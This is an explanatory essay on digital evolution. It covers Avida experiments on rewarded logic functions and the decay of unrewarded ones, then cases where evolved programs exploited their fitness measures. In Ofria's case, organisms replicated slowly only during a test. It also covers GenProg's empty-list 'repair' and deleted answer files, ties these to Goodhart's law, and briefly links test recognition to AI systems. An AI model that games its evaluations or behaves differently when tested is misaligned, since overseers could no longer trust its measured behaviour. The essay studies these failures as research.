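Harmful mutations immediately preceded EQU in five of the 23 populations, and reversing them eliminated the function in three. Three cases are too few to establish how important harmful mutations are in general. Covert, Lenski and colleagues tested this in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) by preventing harmful mutations in some populations. Those populations reached lower fitness than the ones where harmful mutations could occur.

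Of the 23 mutations that completed EQU, 20 destroyed at least one function that the parent had performed, and 13 made copying less efficient. Lenski and colleagues calculated that 20 of the 23 would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded. So the imposed reward was decisive for the final step as well as for the simpler functions before it.

### How much depended on the ladder

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by studying a function that could be built from simpler, useful ones. They replied that Darwin's theory requires exactly this. The reply is sound for a test of that theory, which predicts that complex features evolve when intermediate forms are useful and rarely otherwise. The two groups of 50 populations differed as predicted. Lenski also told O'Neill that the result holds only if the environment favours some of the transitional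 forms.

Rewarding only the desired function was not enough to produce it, even though its reward was the largest available. The designers also had to reward simpler functions that contributed to it. They could do so because they knew how the functions were related. All nine can be built from nand, and the number of operations each one needs gave a natural scale of difficulty. The need to reward simpler steps is a practical difficulty for anyone who wants to evolve a particular function, because most goals do not come with such a scale. Someone trying to evolve artificial fish that swim in schools, for example, has no comparable list of simpler behaviours and no obvious way to decide how much to reward each one.

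Avida's designers had used intermediate rewards from the beginning. In the 1994 experiments of Adami and Brown, the goal was addition, and a correct sum brought a program 100 extra units of processor time, compared with an average allowance of 30. A program also received 7 units for each instruction that read or wrote a number, and 30 for writing out the last number it had read. Each of these rewards was available up to three times. Adami and Brown pointed out that the bonuses formed a gradient that led to addition from many directions, rather than favouring one solution. They also acknowledged that having so few rewards restricted the kinds of solution that could evolve.

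The size of the rewards also affects whether tasks evolve. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, kept the tasks but reduced their effect on fitness. With Avida's default rewards, all the logic operations routinely evolved. When an operation raised fitness by about 20%, only half of them did. At 7.5% or less, no new operations evolved, and populations lost those they already had. The formula for fitness helps explain this. If a task raises merit by 7.5% but lengthens gestation by 5%, the net advantage is only about 2.4%, while copying errors continually damage the code for it. Even the smallest reward in the 2003 experiment doubled merit, so its success is little evidence of how much a population would evolve with small rewards.

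Another experiment suggests that competition for rewards can make the same ladder much more effective. In the 2003 experiment the rewards were inexhaustible, so an organism earned the full bonus for a function no matter how many others performed it. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016), which used the same kind of environment, points out that this makes fitness independent of how common a type is. Ofria later repeated the EQU experiment with limited resources, so the reward for a task fell as more organisms performed it. Zimmer (2005) reported in the magazine *Discover* that EQU then evolved in every trial and took only a fifth of the time. Several types specialising in different tasks evolved side by side, instead of a single dominant type, and Ofria suspected that this diversity gave the population more chances to find EQU.

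### How to classify Avida

Published descriptions of selection in Avida conflict. The International Society for Artificial Life's online encyclopedia gives Avida as an example of implicit fitness, because organisms reproduce according to the rules of their world and the population changes as a result. It contrasts this with "explicit fitness", where the system assigns each individual a fitness and copies it accordingly. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) also calls selection in Avida implicit, because faster replicators are more likely to leave offspring. But *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes a combination of an intrinsic criterion, self-reproduction, and an extrinsic one that the researcher provides. Adami and Brown's original paper had already called the selection implicit while also stating that the task was entirely under the experimenter's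 control.

These descriptions are compatible because who does the copying is a separate question from who sets the criterion. The organisms copy their own genomes, and the software gives each offspring a processor and a cell but will not duplicate an organism that fails to copy itself. ISAL is right that nobody assigns an Avida organism its fitness. The experimenter assigns a value to each task, but an organism's fitness also depends on how efficiently it reproduces.

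Lenski and colleagues split the criterion into two parts by expressing fitness as the product of replication efficiency and computational merit. Replication efficiency is the length of the genome divided by the processor time needed to reproduce, and computational merit is the product of the rewards for logic functions. Selection on replication efficiency is implicit, since a more economical copying routine helps an organism only by producing offspring sooner. Selection on computational merit is imposed, because EQU was worth a factor of 32 only because the researchers chose that reward. When they removed the rewards for the other eight functions, performing those functions did not raise an organism's computational merit.

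Avida's rewards resemble food in a natural environment, but the designers decided which abilities to reward. A defender of the implicit label could argue that the resemblance makes the rewards part of the environment. Adami compared the computations to the chemical reactions from which microbes obtain energy, and nobody calls the glucose that Lenski feeds his bacteria a fitness function. In both cases, a useful ability speeds up reproduction. But while Lenski decides how much glucose to supply, chemistry determines how much energy a bacterium can extract from it. In Avida, no law of the simulated world connects comparing two strings with a faster processor. The designers made that connection for each function and gave the highest reward to the ability they wanted to study.

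Avida therefore mixes implicit and imposed fitness, and the experimenter controls the proportions. *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* compared environments with 78, 10 and no rewarded computations. With no rewards, organisms evolved only the genes for replication, and fitness was as implicit as in Tierra. Adding rewards makes part of the selection imposed. Limiting the resources brings back some of what made Tierra interesting, because the value of a task then depends on what the other organisms are doing. The experimenter still decides which tasks can be rewarded.

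Selection on copying needs no observer, because a program that copies itself badly leaves fewer offspring whether or not anyone measures it. Selection on logic functions, by contrast, relies on software that checks only the inputs and the output, which left the organisms free to evolve methods that no programmer would have chosen. Adami told Zimmer that some of the evolved ways of adding numbers looked "completely insane", although the sums were correct. Testing outputs is a good way to select for a logic function, since the function consists only of producing the right output for any input. It is less reliable when the test only samples what the experimenter cares about, as Ofria discovered when he tried to use a test to stop his organisms from adapting.

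## What happened to abilities that were no longer rewarded

In the 2003 experiment on EQU, populations that were not rewarded for the simpler functions did not keep those functions when they arose. There are many examples in nature of functional decay, the loss over generations of an ability that selection no longer rewards. Cave animals, for instance, often lose their eyes and pigment. Eyes may disappear because mutations that damage them do no harm in the dark, or because losing them is an advantage. Darwin suggested that eyes are a liability to burrowing rodents because they are prone to infection.

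In her 2005 doctoral thesis, *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, Ostrowski used Avida to distinguish between these explanations. She published the study with Ofria and Lenski in 2007 as *Ecological specialization and adaptive decay in digital organisms*.

### From nine rewards to one

Ostrowski first evolved populations for 100,000 updates with rewards for all nine logic functions, and took the most common genotype from each of ten populations. These ten generalists performed six to nine functions, 7.3 on average, and each performed EQU exactly once per life cycle. Their genomes contained 59 to 124 instructions.

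Each generalist then founded ten populations of 3,600 organisms in an environment that rewarded only EQU. Organisms now earned the reward every time they performed EQU. After another 100,000 updates, fitness had risen in all 100 populations. In 95 of them, the most common organism performed EQU more often than its ancestor had, in many cases tens or hundreds of times per life cycle.

The 100 populations started with 630 unrewarded functions in total. Ostrowski counted 470 mutations that permanently removed at least one function, and some removed several. This suggests that the populations lost about three-quarters or more of their unrewarded functions. Only seven populations lost all of them.

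### Three ways to lose a function

A mutation can damage an unrewarded function without affecting how many offspring the organism leaves, so the damage can spread by chance. Biologists call this mutation accumulation.

A mutation can also break one function while helping the organism in another way. It might make the code for EQU run more often but disrupt instructions that NOR needs, or it might stop the organism from using processor time on an unrewarded task. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy, in which the same mutation improves fitness in one environment and reduces it in another.

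Finally, a loss can spread by hitchhiking. The organisms in this experiment reproduced asexually, so each offspring inherited its parent's whole genome, apart from new mutations. Suppose an organism that has lost XOR acquires a mutation that improves EQU. Its descendants may take over the population, and XOR then disappears even though losing it gave no advantage. A slightly harmful mutation can spread in the same way if the beneficial one outweighs it.

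### How fast an unused function disappears

The neutral case is easy to calculate. Suppose a function needs 19 instructions, like the shortest hand-written program for EQU. Suppose also that each instruction has a 0.0025 probability of a copying error, as in the 2003 experiment, and that any error destroys the function. An offspring then inherits the function intact with probability

(1 − 0.0025)^19 = 0.9536

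About 4.6% of offspring lose it in each generation. The expected share of lineages that still have it after *t* generations is 0.9536^*t*, which reaches one half when

*t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9536 = 14.6

So half of the lineages lose the function in about 15 generations, and fewer than 1% still have it after 100.

This calculation assumes that the function has no effect on reproduction, that its instructions do nothing else useful, and that errors occur independently. It also ignores insertions, deletions, and later mutations that might restore the function. In real programs, some copying errors are harmless, which slows the decay. But useless code can take up processor time, which gives organisms that lose it a small advantage and speeds the decay. The smooth curve is an average over many populations. In any one population, the function can disappear abruptly if a beneficial mutation arises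 in an organism that lacks it.

Ostrowski used a lower error rate, an average of 0.08 substitutions per genome. In a genome of 100 instructions, that is 0.0008 per instruction, and the same 19-instruction function would disappear from half of the lineages in about 46 generations. Her runs were far longer. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) used two of the same generalists in runs of 100,000 updates, which averaged 11,223 generations for descendants of one and 2,845 for descendants of the other. Copying errors alone therefore had ample time to destroy the unrewarded functions, so the survival of some of them needs explaining.

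### Which mutations did the damage

Ostrowski traced the line of descent from each generalist to the final organism. She identified the mutation that had removed each missing function and measured that mutation's effect on fitness in the environment that rewarded only EQU. If a function had been lost more than once, she counted only the final loss.

She treated beneficial mutations as evidence of antagonistic pleiotropy, and neutral or harmful ones as evidence of mutation accumulation. A neutral or harmful mutation that spread by hitchhiking therefore counts as mutation accumulation. This scheme also doesn't distinguish mutations that improved EQU from those that only saved processor time.

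Of the 470 mutations that removed functions, 303 were neutral or harmful, which suggests that mutation accumulation was the main cause. However, the other 167, or 36%, were beneficial, compared with only 24% of all other mutations on the same lines of descent. If the losses had matched the background rate for each generalist, only about 110 would have been beneficial. Losses were beneficial more often than other mutations in eight of the ten generalists, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In one of those seven, the difference was no longer significant when Ostrowski excluded steps that involved several mutations at once.

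Beneficial mutations therefore caused a minority of the losses, but more than expected from their overall frequency. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* cites the 2007 study as finding that antagonistic pleiotropy was the "primary cause" of specialisation in Avida, which is a stronger claim than the counts in the thesis support.

Ostrowski repeated the experiment at two other mutation rates, one ten times lower and one three times higher, and adjusted the length of the runs to keep the total supply of mutations about the same. Beneficial mutations accounted for about 41% of losses at the lower rate and 30% at the higher rate. At both rates, beneficial mutations were again more common among losses than among other mutations for eight of the ten generalists, though fewer of the differences were significant.

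Researchers have also revised their explanation of similar losses in bacteria. Lenski's populations of *E. coli* evolved for decades with glucose as their only source of carbon and energy, and they became less able to use some other nutrients. In *The Origins of Specialization*, Cooper (2014) explains that separate populations had similar losses early in the experiment, which suggested trade-offs. In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) concluded instead that the losses occurred mainly because neutral mutations had accumulated. The relative importance of the two causes may well differ between bacteria and Avida.

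### Functions that survived without a reward

Some functions survived in every population descended from the same generalist. All ten populations from the first generalist kept OR, and all ten from the third kept both AND and OR. To test whether too few mutations had occurred to destroy these functions, Ostrowski evolved ten more populations from the third generalist with no rewards at all, even for EQU. They lost every function, so enough mutations had occurred to destroy AND and OR, and the reward for EQU must have been protecting them.

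Ostrowski disabled the generalists' instructions one at a time, as Lenski and colleagues had done, and checked which functions still worked. In the first generalist, EQU depended on every instruction that OR needed. Any single change that disabled OR also disabled EQU, so the organism lost its reward. Across the ten generalists, functions that shared all their code with EQU were the most likely to survive, and the chance of survival fell rapidly as the number of unshared instructions increased.

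Sharing has such a large effect because an error in shared code also destroys EQU, and an organism without EQU leaves few descendants. Among the lineages that keep EQU, only errors in unshared code can remove the other function. If 14 of that function's 19 instructions are shared, the calculated time for half of these lineages to lose it rises from about 15 generations to 55. If all 19 are shared, no single error of the kind in the decay calculation can remove the function and leave EQU intact.

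OR had become a correlated trait, meaning that it changed because it was linked to another trait under selection. In one population from the first generalist, the final organism performed EQU 361 times and OR 91 times per life cycle, while its ancestor had performed each once. Someone who saw only the increase in OR might reasonably conclude that the environment rewarded it.

Evolution can remove an ability that shares code with a rewarded function if selection acts against that ability. In their 2015 experiments, Ostrowski and colleagues continued to reward EQU but took processor time away from organisms that performed OR. All 100 populations started from the first generalist lost OR. Organisms can build EQU from simpler operations in more than one way, so evolution could separate functions that had shared code.

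AND was harder to eliminate. In some populations from the third generalist, organisms evolved to perform AND more often despite a penalty for it, because selection for EQU increased both. Each performance of EQU added 5 to an organism's multiplier for processor time, while each performance of AND subtracted only 2. An organism that performed both three times had a multiplier of 15 − 6 = 9, so it still received much more processor time than one that performed neither. EQU improved most in populations that lost AND, but some populations had to pass through less successful intermediate forms to lose it.

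### The loss of mating signals

Weigel, Testa and colleagues (2015), in *Context matters*, studied the loss of a mating signal. They modified Avida so that organisms reproduced sexually, and gave each organism one instruction for sending signals and another for receiving them. A receiver remembered up to eight signals and, under full preference, chose the sender with the highest merit. Both instructions used processor time.

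All the experimental populations came from one in which organisms had to signal in order to mate. The researchers kept this requirement in some populations and removed it in others, where an organism that received no signal mated with a random partner. They also varied three other conditions:

- The preference for high-merit signallers was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or zero.
- The maximum population size ranged from about 340 to 7,140.
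- The two instructions started either next to each other or as far apart as possible in the genome.

Each combination had 50 populations, which evolved for about 700 generations.

A preference of only 25% was enough to maintain signalling. As long as there was some preference, its strength made no significant difference to how much signalling disappeared. When organisms had neither a preference nor a requirement to signal, signalling no longer helped them to mate, and the populations lost much of it. These losses were greatest and least predictable in small populations, where chance has more influence.

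Populations that required signals but had no preference went extinct because receivers could not identify mates. Weigel and colleagues call this total signal loss, but it does not show functional decay, since the organisms died out instead of surviving without the ability. The informative populations are those that could continue mating without signals.

The position of the two instructions mattered mainly when signalling was compulsory. Organisms then lost signalling more often if the instructions started far apart. Being close together links two instructions less strongly than the shared code in Ostrowski's generalists links abilities. Neighbouring instructions tend to stay together when two parents' genomes recombine, but a mutation can still destroy one and leave the other intact.

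Weigel and colleagues describe optional signals as selectively neutral when there is no preference for them. But sending a signal still used processor time, so losing it may have been slightly beneficial. Their results show that signalling declined without a mating advantage. Unlike Ostrowski, they did not measure the effects of individual mutations, so they could not determine how much of the decline was neutral.

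### How much reward an ability needs

A designer who starts with a capable program and rewards only one of its abilities cannot expect the others to remain. An ability persists over many generations only if selection rewards it or something it is tied to.

The reward must also be large enough to offset copying errors. In the 19-instruction example, 95.36% of an organism's offspring inherit the function. Organisms with the function must therefore leave at least 1 / 0.9536 = 1.049 times as many offspring as those without it, an advantage of about 5% after subtracting any offspring lost to performing the function, or the function will decline. A function that needs 35 instructions, as EQU did in one of the 2003 populations, would require an advantage of about 9%. Nelson and Sanford's finding that a 7.5% benefit was too small to preserve a logic function is consistent with these figures, although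 the threshold depends on the mutation rate and on how easily errors break the code.

The designer would also need to test the unrewarded abilities directly. In Ostrowski's experiment, fitness rose in every population while most of the unrewarded functions disappeared, so someone who monitored only fitness would have missed the losses.

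## How evolving programs exploited the schemes imposed on them

Testing organisms directly can also go wrong, because selection then acts on how they behave during the test. Charles Ofria discovered this in Avida when he used a test to stop his organisms from evolving faster reproduction. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) describes the case in a collection of accounts by researchers whose evolving programs surprised them.

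### Ofria's replication test

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve at high mutation rates, when an organism can leave more descendants by performing rewarded tasks or by having a genome that mutations are less likely to damage. To study resistance to damage separately, he tried to hold replication rates constant by removing every mutation that increased them.

Ofria set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred. The software then ran the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and left the others in the population. Replication rates remained constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later they began to rise.

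Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, whereas organisms in the population received random ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs, so the software kept them. Back in the population, they replicated faster than their ancestors had. In Zimmer's earlier article in *Discover*, Ofria said instead that the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test. Either response would have lowered the measured replication rate, since an organism that processes no numbers earns no rewards.

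Ofria's software deleted mutants that were fast everywhere and kept those that were fast only outside the test, so the test selected for organisms that behaved differently in the two environments. The organisms could evolve this difference without understanding that they were being tested, because mutation only had to produce some whose behaviour depended on the input numbers.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the population. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from the task in the population.

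Avida's rewards still favoured fast replication, while Ofria's rule penalised it only where his software measured it, so an organism could do well under both by replicating slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere. The solution that finally worked was to track replication rates along each lineage and remove, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

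### Why performing a task occasionally pays

A toy model, much simpler than Avida, shows why chance behaviour can be an advantage. Suppose each newborn organism takes one test, in which it performs a task with probability *p*. If it performs the task, the software deletes it, so it passes with probability 1 − *p*. A survivor performs the task with the same probability in the population and reproduces at the rate 1 + *gp*. Here 1 is the rate of an organism that never performs the task, and *g* is the increase for one that always does. The organism's expected reproductive success is

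*W* = (1 − *p*)(1 + *gp*)

An organism that never performs the task has *W* = 1, and one that always does has *W* = 0. The slope of *W* is *g* − 1 − 2*gp*, which is zero at

*p* = (*g* − 1) / (2*g*)

If *g* is 1 or less, as when the task only doubles the replication rate, the best strategy is never to perform it. If the task quadruples the rate, *g* is 3 and the best *p* is 1/3. Two-thirds of these organisms pass the test and then reproduce at twice the basic rate, so *W* is 4/3. If the task multiplies the rate by 32, as the reward for EQU did for merit in the 2003 experiment, the best *p* is 0.48 and *W* is about 8.3. As *g* increases further, the best *p* approaches one half.

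Repeating the test reduces the advantage but may not eliminate it. If an organism must pass *n* independent tests, its chance of survival is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the best *p* becomes (*g* − *n*) / (*g*(*n* + 1)) if *g* is greater than *n*. Three tests are enough to remove the advantage of a task that quadruples the rate. But an organism that performs the 32-fold task about 6% of the time still does 54% better after ten tests than one that never performs it.

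The model tests every newborn, but Ofria's software tested only mutants, so an organism that had passed could leave untested, unmutated copies. If a fifth of offspring go untested, the best *p* for the task that quadruples the rate rises from 0.33 to 0.46.

### Programs that satisfied a fitness function

Ofria's organisms copied themselves. In the following cases, an algorithm chose the parents using a fitness function and copied them, but the programs evolved ways of scoring well that their designers had not wanted.

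In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks controlling their joints. To get them to walk, he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. If the score follows the centre of mass, a falling creature's score is roughly proportional to its height. A uniform pole ten metres tall moves its centre of mass five metres sideways by falling, which averages half a metre per second over the ten seconds, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

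Peter Krcah had more trouble with jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that didn't move at all. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. Some creatures then scored almost ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The new score excluded motionless towers but still rewarded tall creatures. Lehman and colleagues don't report a further repair.

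*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving variants of it and is designed to work without a formal specification of what the software should do. GenProg bases a variant's fitness on the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

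In the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) reports that more tests led to a better repair. For example, checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input would rule out the empty list. He also describes a web server with a security flaw in how it handled POST requests, which send data to the server. With only five tests, GenProg removed the ability to handle POST requests altogether. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

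In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier. A landing aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the evolved software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt wanted the aircraft to stop quickly and safely, so low mechanical stress earned a good score. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They created forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress. Low stress was a sensible thing to reward, so the remedy in such a case is to correct the calculation.

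### Goodhart's law

Lehman and colleagues relate these cases to Goodhart's law. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

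Speed is a reasonable measure of walking if the creatures all move with their limbs. But Sims used speed as the target, so selection favoured anything that increased it, until the population consisted of creatures whose speed had nothing to do with walking. *Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation goes beyond the range where the measure and the goal are correlated. The term comes from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law.

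Krcah's towers fit causal Goodhart as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it, where the relationship between the measure and the goal is not causal. Jumping raises a creature's centre of gravity, but making the creature taller also raises it without causing a jump. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are only imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team chooses its players by height alone. In adversarial Goodhart, agents game the measure. Ofria's organisms come closest to this, although selection can produce the same result among programs that have no aims.

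An imperfect score may be useful despite Goodhart's law. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount.

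Rare but enormous scoring errors can largely stop selection from improving a population. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error. If both follow normal distributions with the same spread, then on average half of any advantage in score reflects better quality, so selecting higher scores keeps improving the population. If the error is instead usually small but occasionally enormous, the highest scores come almost entirely from the error, and the winner's expected quality is only about average.

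Krcah's revised score resembles the second situation, because a few unusual bodies scored far above any real jumper. The empty list is an example of actual harm, because the original program sometimes sorted correctly and its replacement could never sort a non-empty list.

### Wrong scores, faulty simulators and unrepresentative tests

A measure can fail for different reasons, so a designer who knows that it has failed must still find out what to repair. Sims's simulator handled falling creatures well enough, but his score rewarded something other than walking. Feldt's score was reasonable, but his simulator calculated it from a false value. Ofria's software accurately measured how organisms replicated in the test, but they behaved differently in the population.

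A designer can often tell these faults apart by running a high-scoring program under different conditions. If the program still scores well with correct physics but does something unwanted, the score rewards the wrong behavior. If the high score disappears when the physics is corrected, the simulator had an error. If the program does well in the test but behaves differently where it will be used, the test does not represent that environment.

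Faulty simulators are a particular risk in evolutionary experiments because programs that benefit from an error leave more copies. The simulator in Sims's swimming experiments used the Euler method, which calculates motion in small steps and ignores how forces change within each step. The resulting errors can add energy. For a weight on a spring, the method multiplies the energy by 1 + (*ωh*)² at every step, where *h* is the length of the step and *ω* measures how fast the weight oscillates. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight with *ω* = 1 gains about 1% in energy over one second, while one oscillating ten times as fast gains about 170%. Some of Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the simulator's errors propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

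Correcting one error in a fitness function may only reveal another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the fitness function was the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms. The best solution placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but they ended the collaboration after the next solutions violated another physical law.

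Tests can be unrepresentative even when the experimenters, unlike Ofria, are not trying to filter out an ability. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible every generation so that networks could not inherit the answers. But food and poison always alternated, so networks with almost no connections did well by reversing their response after each reward or punishment, without using any information about the object. Randomising the order solved the problem.

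Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real, reconfigurable chip, so there was no simulator to exploit. After 5,000 generations the circuit could distinguish perfectly between two electrical signals of different frequencies, but it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. The test was accurate but covered too few conditions. The same limitation matters for AI systems that recognise tests or do well only on a benchmark.

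Some cases don't fit clearly into one category. In another experiment with GenProg, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the test software handled missing files in a way that gave every program a perfect score. The comparison was a sensible criterion, but the programs could alter the answers it used. This case is closest to a faulty simulator, since the scoring system failed. Protecting the files would fix the problem without changing the goal.

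### More descendants without a better score

A program can also gain an advantage when the score, the simulator and the test all work as intended. In early experiments that evolved computer programs, the programs kept growing, and much of their code could be removed without changing what they did. This growth, which researchers call bloat, eventually made the programs so large that testing them made the experiments extremely slow.

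Suppose a program has 20 instructions that all matter, and the algorithm changes one randomly chosen instruction in each offspring. Every offspring then has a change in working code. If a second program has the same 20 instructions plus 80 useless ones, the change hits useless code in about four out of five of its offspring. Both programs have the same score and so produce the same number of offspring on average, but the second one's offspring are more likely to keep that score and become parents. This advantage depends on changing one instruction per program. If each instruction had its own fixed risk of mutation, the extra code would not protect the rest.

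The designer imposed selection on the score, but selection on the ability to survive copying was implicit, even though the programs did not copy themselves. Bloat also worked against the designer's aim by slowing improvement, because fewer mutations changed how a program behaved.

### How often does this happen?

Lehman and colleagues' collection is good evidence that evolving programs can exploit fitness functions in many kinds of system, but it doesn't show what proportion of experiments are affected. They asked researchers for surprising stories through mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them. Nobody counted the experiments in which the fitness function worked as intended. The contributors also judged for themselves what was surprising, although many of them supplied first-hand knowledge that a later investigator could not have recovered.

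Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between the intended and actual criterion is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. This is an informed judgement that compares only kinds of surprise, and they suggest surveying researchers to measure how common surprises are. They also point out that papers usually report the final, successful experiment and omit earlier failures. The published literature may therefore understate the problem, while a collection of the best stories may exaggerate it.

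The evidence is better for automated software repair. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the repairs reported for GenProg and two similar systems. Most of the repairs did not produce the right outputs for the inputs in the tests, and had been accepted because the original researchers made errors in evaluating them. The overwhelming majority of the accepted repairs were incorrect and amounted to deleting part of the program's functionality, so the removal of POST requests was not an isolated case. This finding applies to repair systems that relied on particular sets of tests and cannot be extended to virtual creatures or digital organisms.

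Some of GenProg's creators have since taken a more lenient view of such repairs. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) accept that tests specify only part of what a program should do, so it is always possible to pass them without being correct in general, but they argue that deleting functionality is sometimes harmless or even useful. In one of their earlier experiments, a repair closed a security hole in a web server by disabling a rarely used kind of text replacement. When they replayed past requests, the proportion of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. An owner with no programmer available might reasonably prefer this repair to leaving the server open to attack.

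Whether an unexpected solution counts as an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. Antoine Cully and his colleagues evolved ways for a six-legged robot to walk, including ways that kept some of its feet off the ground. They assumed it couldn't walk without using any of its feet, but one evolved solution flipped the robot onto its back and moved it along on its elbows. The researchers counted this as a success because they wanted a wide range of gaits that a damaged robot could fall back on.

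## Picbreeder and other systems in which people chose the parents

A designer may be able to recognise a good result without being able to write a score for it. The experimenters who failed to evolve schooling fish were in this position. Interactive evolution avoids this problem by letting a person choose the parents. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) defines it as evolutionary computation that optimises systems based on subjective human evaluation.

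The program displays a set of variants, and the person picks the ones they like. The program then makes mutated copies of the chosen variants, sometimes combining two parents, and displays these as the next generation. This repeats until the person is satisfied or tired.

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the method in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker* to illustrate how evolution works. His program drew branching figures called biomorphs, whose genes set the number and angle of the branches. A user could produce a variety of insect-like shapes by repeatedly choosing among mutated figures. Karl Sims, who later evolved the virtual creatures that fell over instead of walking, applied the method to pictures in 1991. His genomes were mathematical formulas that gave each pixel its colour, so the program redrew the whole picture when a mutation changed the formula. In a museum exhibit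 two years later, visitors chose pictures by standing in front of displays and could continue where earlier visitors had stopped.

The method can also adjust hearing aids, as Takagi (2002) describes in the Japanese version of *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*. Only the wearer knows how well they hear with each setting, so an algorithm varies the settings and the wearer judges the processed sounds.

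The program does the copying in these systems, but the person sets the criterion, so fitness is imposed. The person doesn't have to put the criterion into words and may change it halfway through.

### How Picbreeder draws and breeds pictures

Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida, created the website Picbreeder with his students and opened it to the public in August 2007. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe its design and first three years in *Picbreeder*.

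There are about 10 to the power 1,444,944 possible full-colour pictures of 500 by 400 pixels, and almost all of them look like noise. Mutating pixels one by one would therefore rarely produce an interesting picture. Picbreeder's genomes are instead small networks of mathematical functions. To draw a picture, the program gives the network each pixel's coordinates, *x* and *y*, and its distance *d* from the centre, and the network returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

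If a network sets brightness to e^(−*x*²), the picture is a bright vertical band that fades equally to the left and right, because *x* and −*x* give the same value. If the network uses sin(10*x*), the picture has vertical stripes. Adding distance, as in sin(10*x* + 5*d*), bends the stripes. A single mutation, such as changing the 10 to 12, can alter the whole picture without destroying its order.

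The first networks in a lineage are very simple. Mutations change the strength of connections and sometimes add a new function or connection, so pictures can become more detailed. The average published image came from a network of about 50 functions and 147 connections.

Users see 15 images at a time and select 1 to 14 of them as parents. When they like a result, they can publish it on the site. Anyone can then branch from it, which means breeding a new series from a copy while the original stays available.

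The networks alone do not explain why so many pictures resemble real things. Secretan and colleagues bred some images by choosing parents at random, for about as many generations as users' images took. The randomly bred images had symmetry and repetition but did not look like anything recognisable, while users' images included faces, animals, landscapes and planets.

### Building on other people's choices

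A person working alone usually gives up after 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder users could start from a complex picture that others had bred. Its published images took a median of 11 generations in the session that produced them, but their full ancestry had a median of 135 generations. One user needed 40 generations to breed a landscape from scratch, and breeding a different landscape from that one took only 14 more.

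Secretan and colleagues point out that only 2% of the 763 top-rated images had evolved within 20 generations, which means that few of them could have come from a typical single-user session. This doesn't show that long ancestries make better pictures, because the other 98% averaged 154 generations, close to the average of 151 for all published images. Among images with at least one rating, the correlation between generations and average rating was only 0.088.

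Branching also meant that users didn't have to agree. The Living Image Project, an earlier website that encoded pictures in a similar way, bred one population for everyone and replaced it after every 300 votes. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and completed 25 generations. Voters had no way to coordinate, so their choices could cancel out, and the population had difficulty evolving towards anything recognisable. On Picbreeder, two people with opposite tastes could start from the same image and breed separate lineages.

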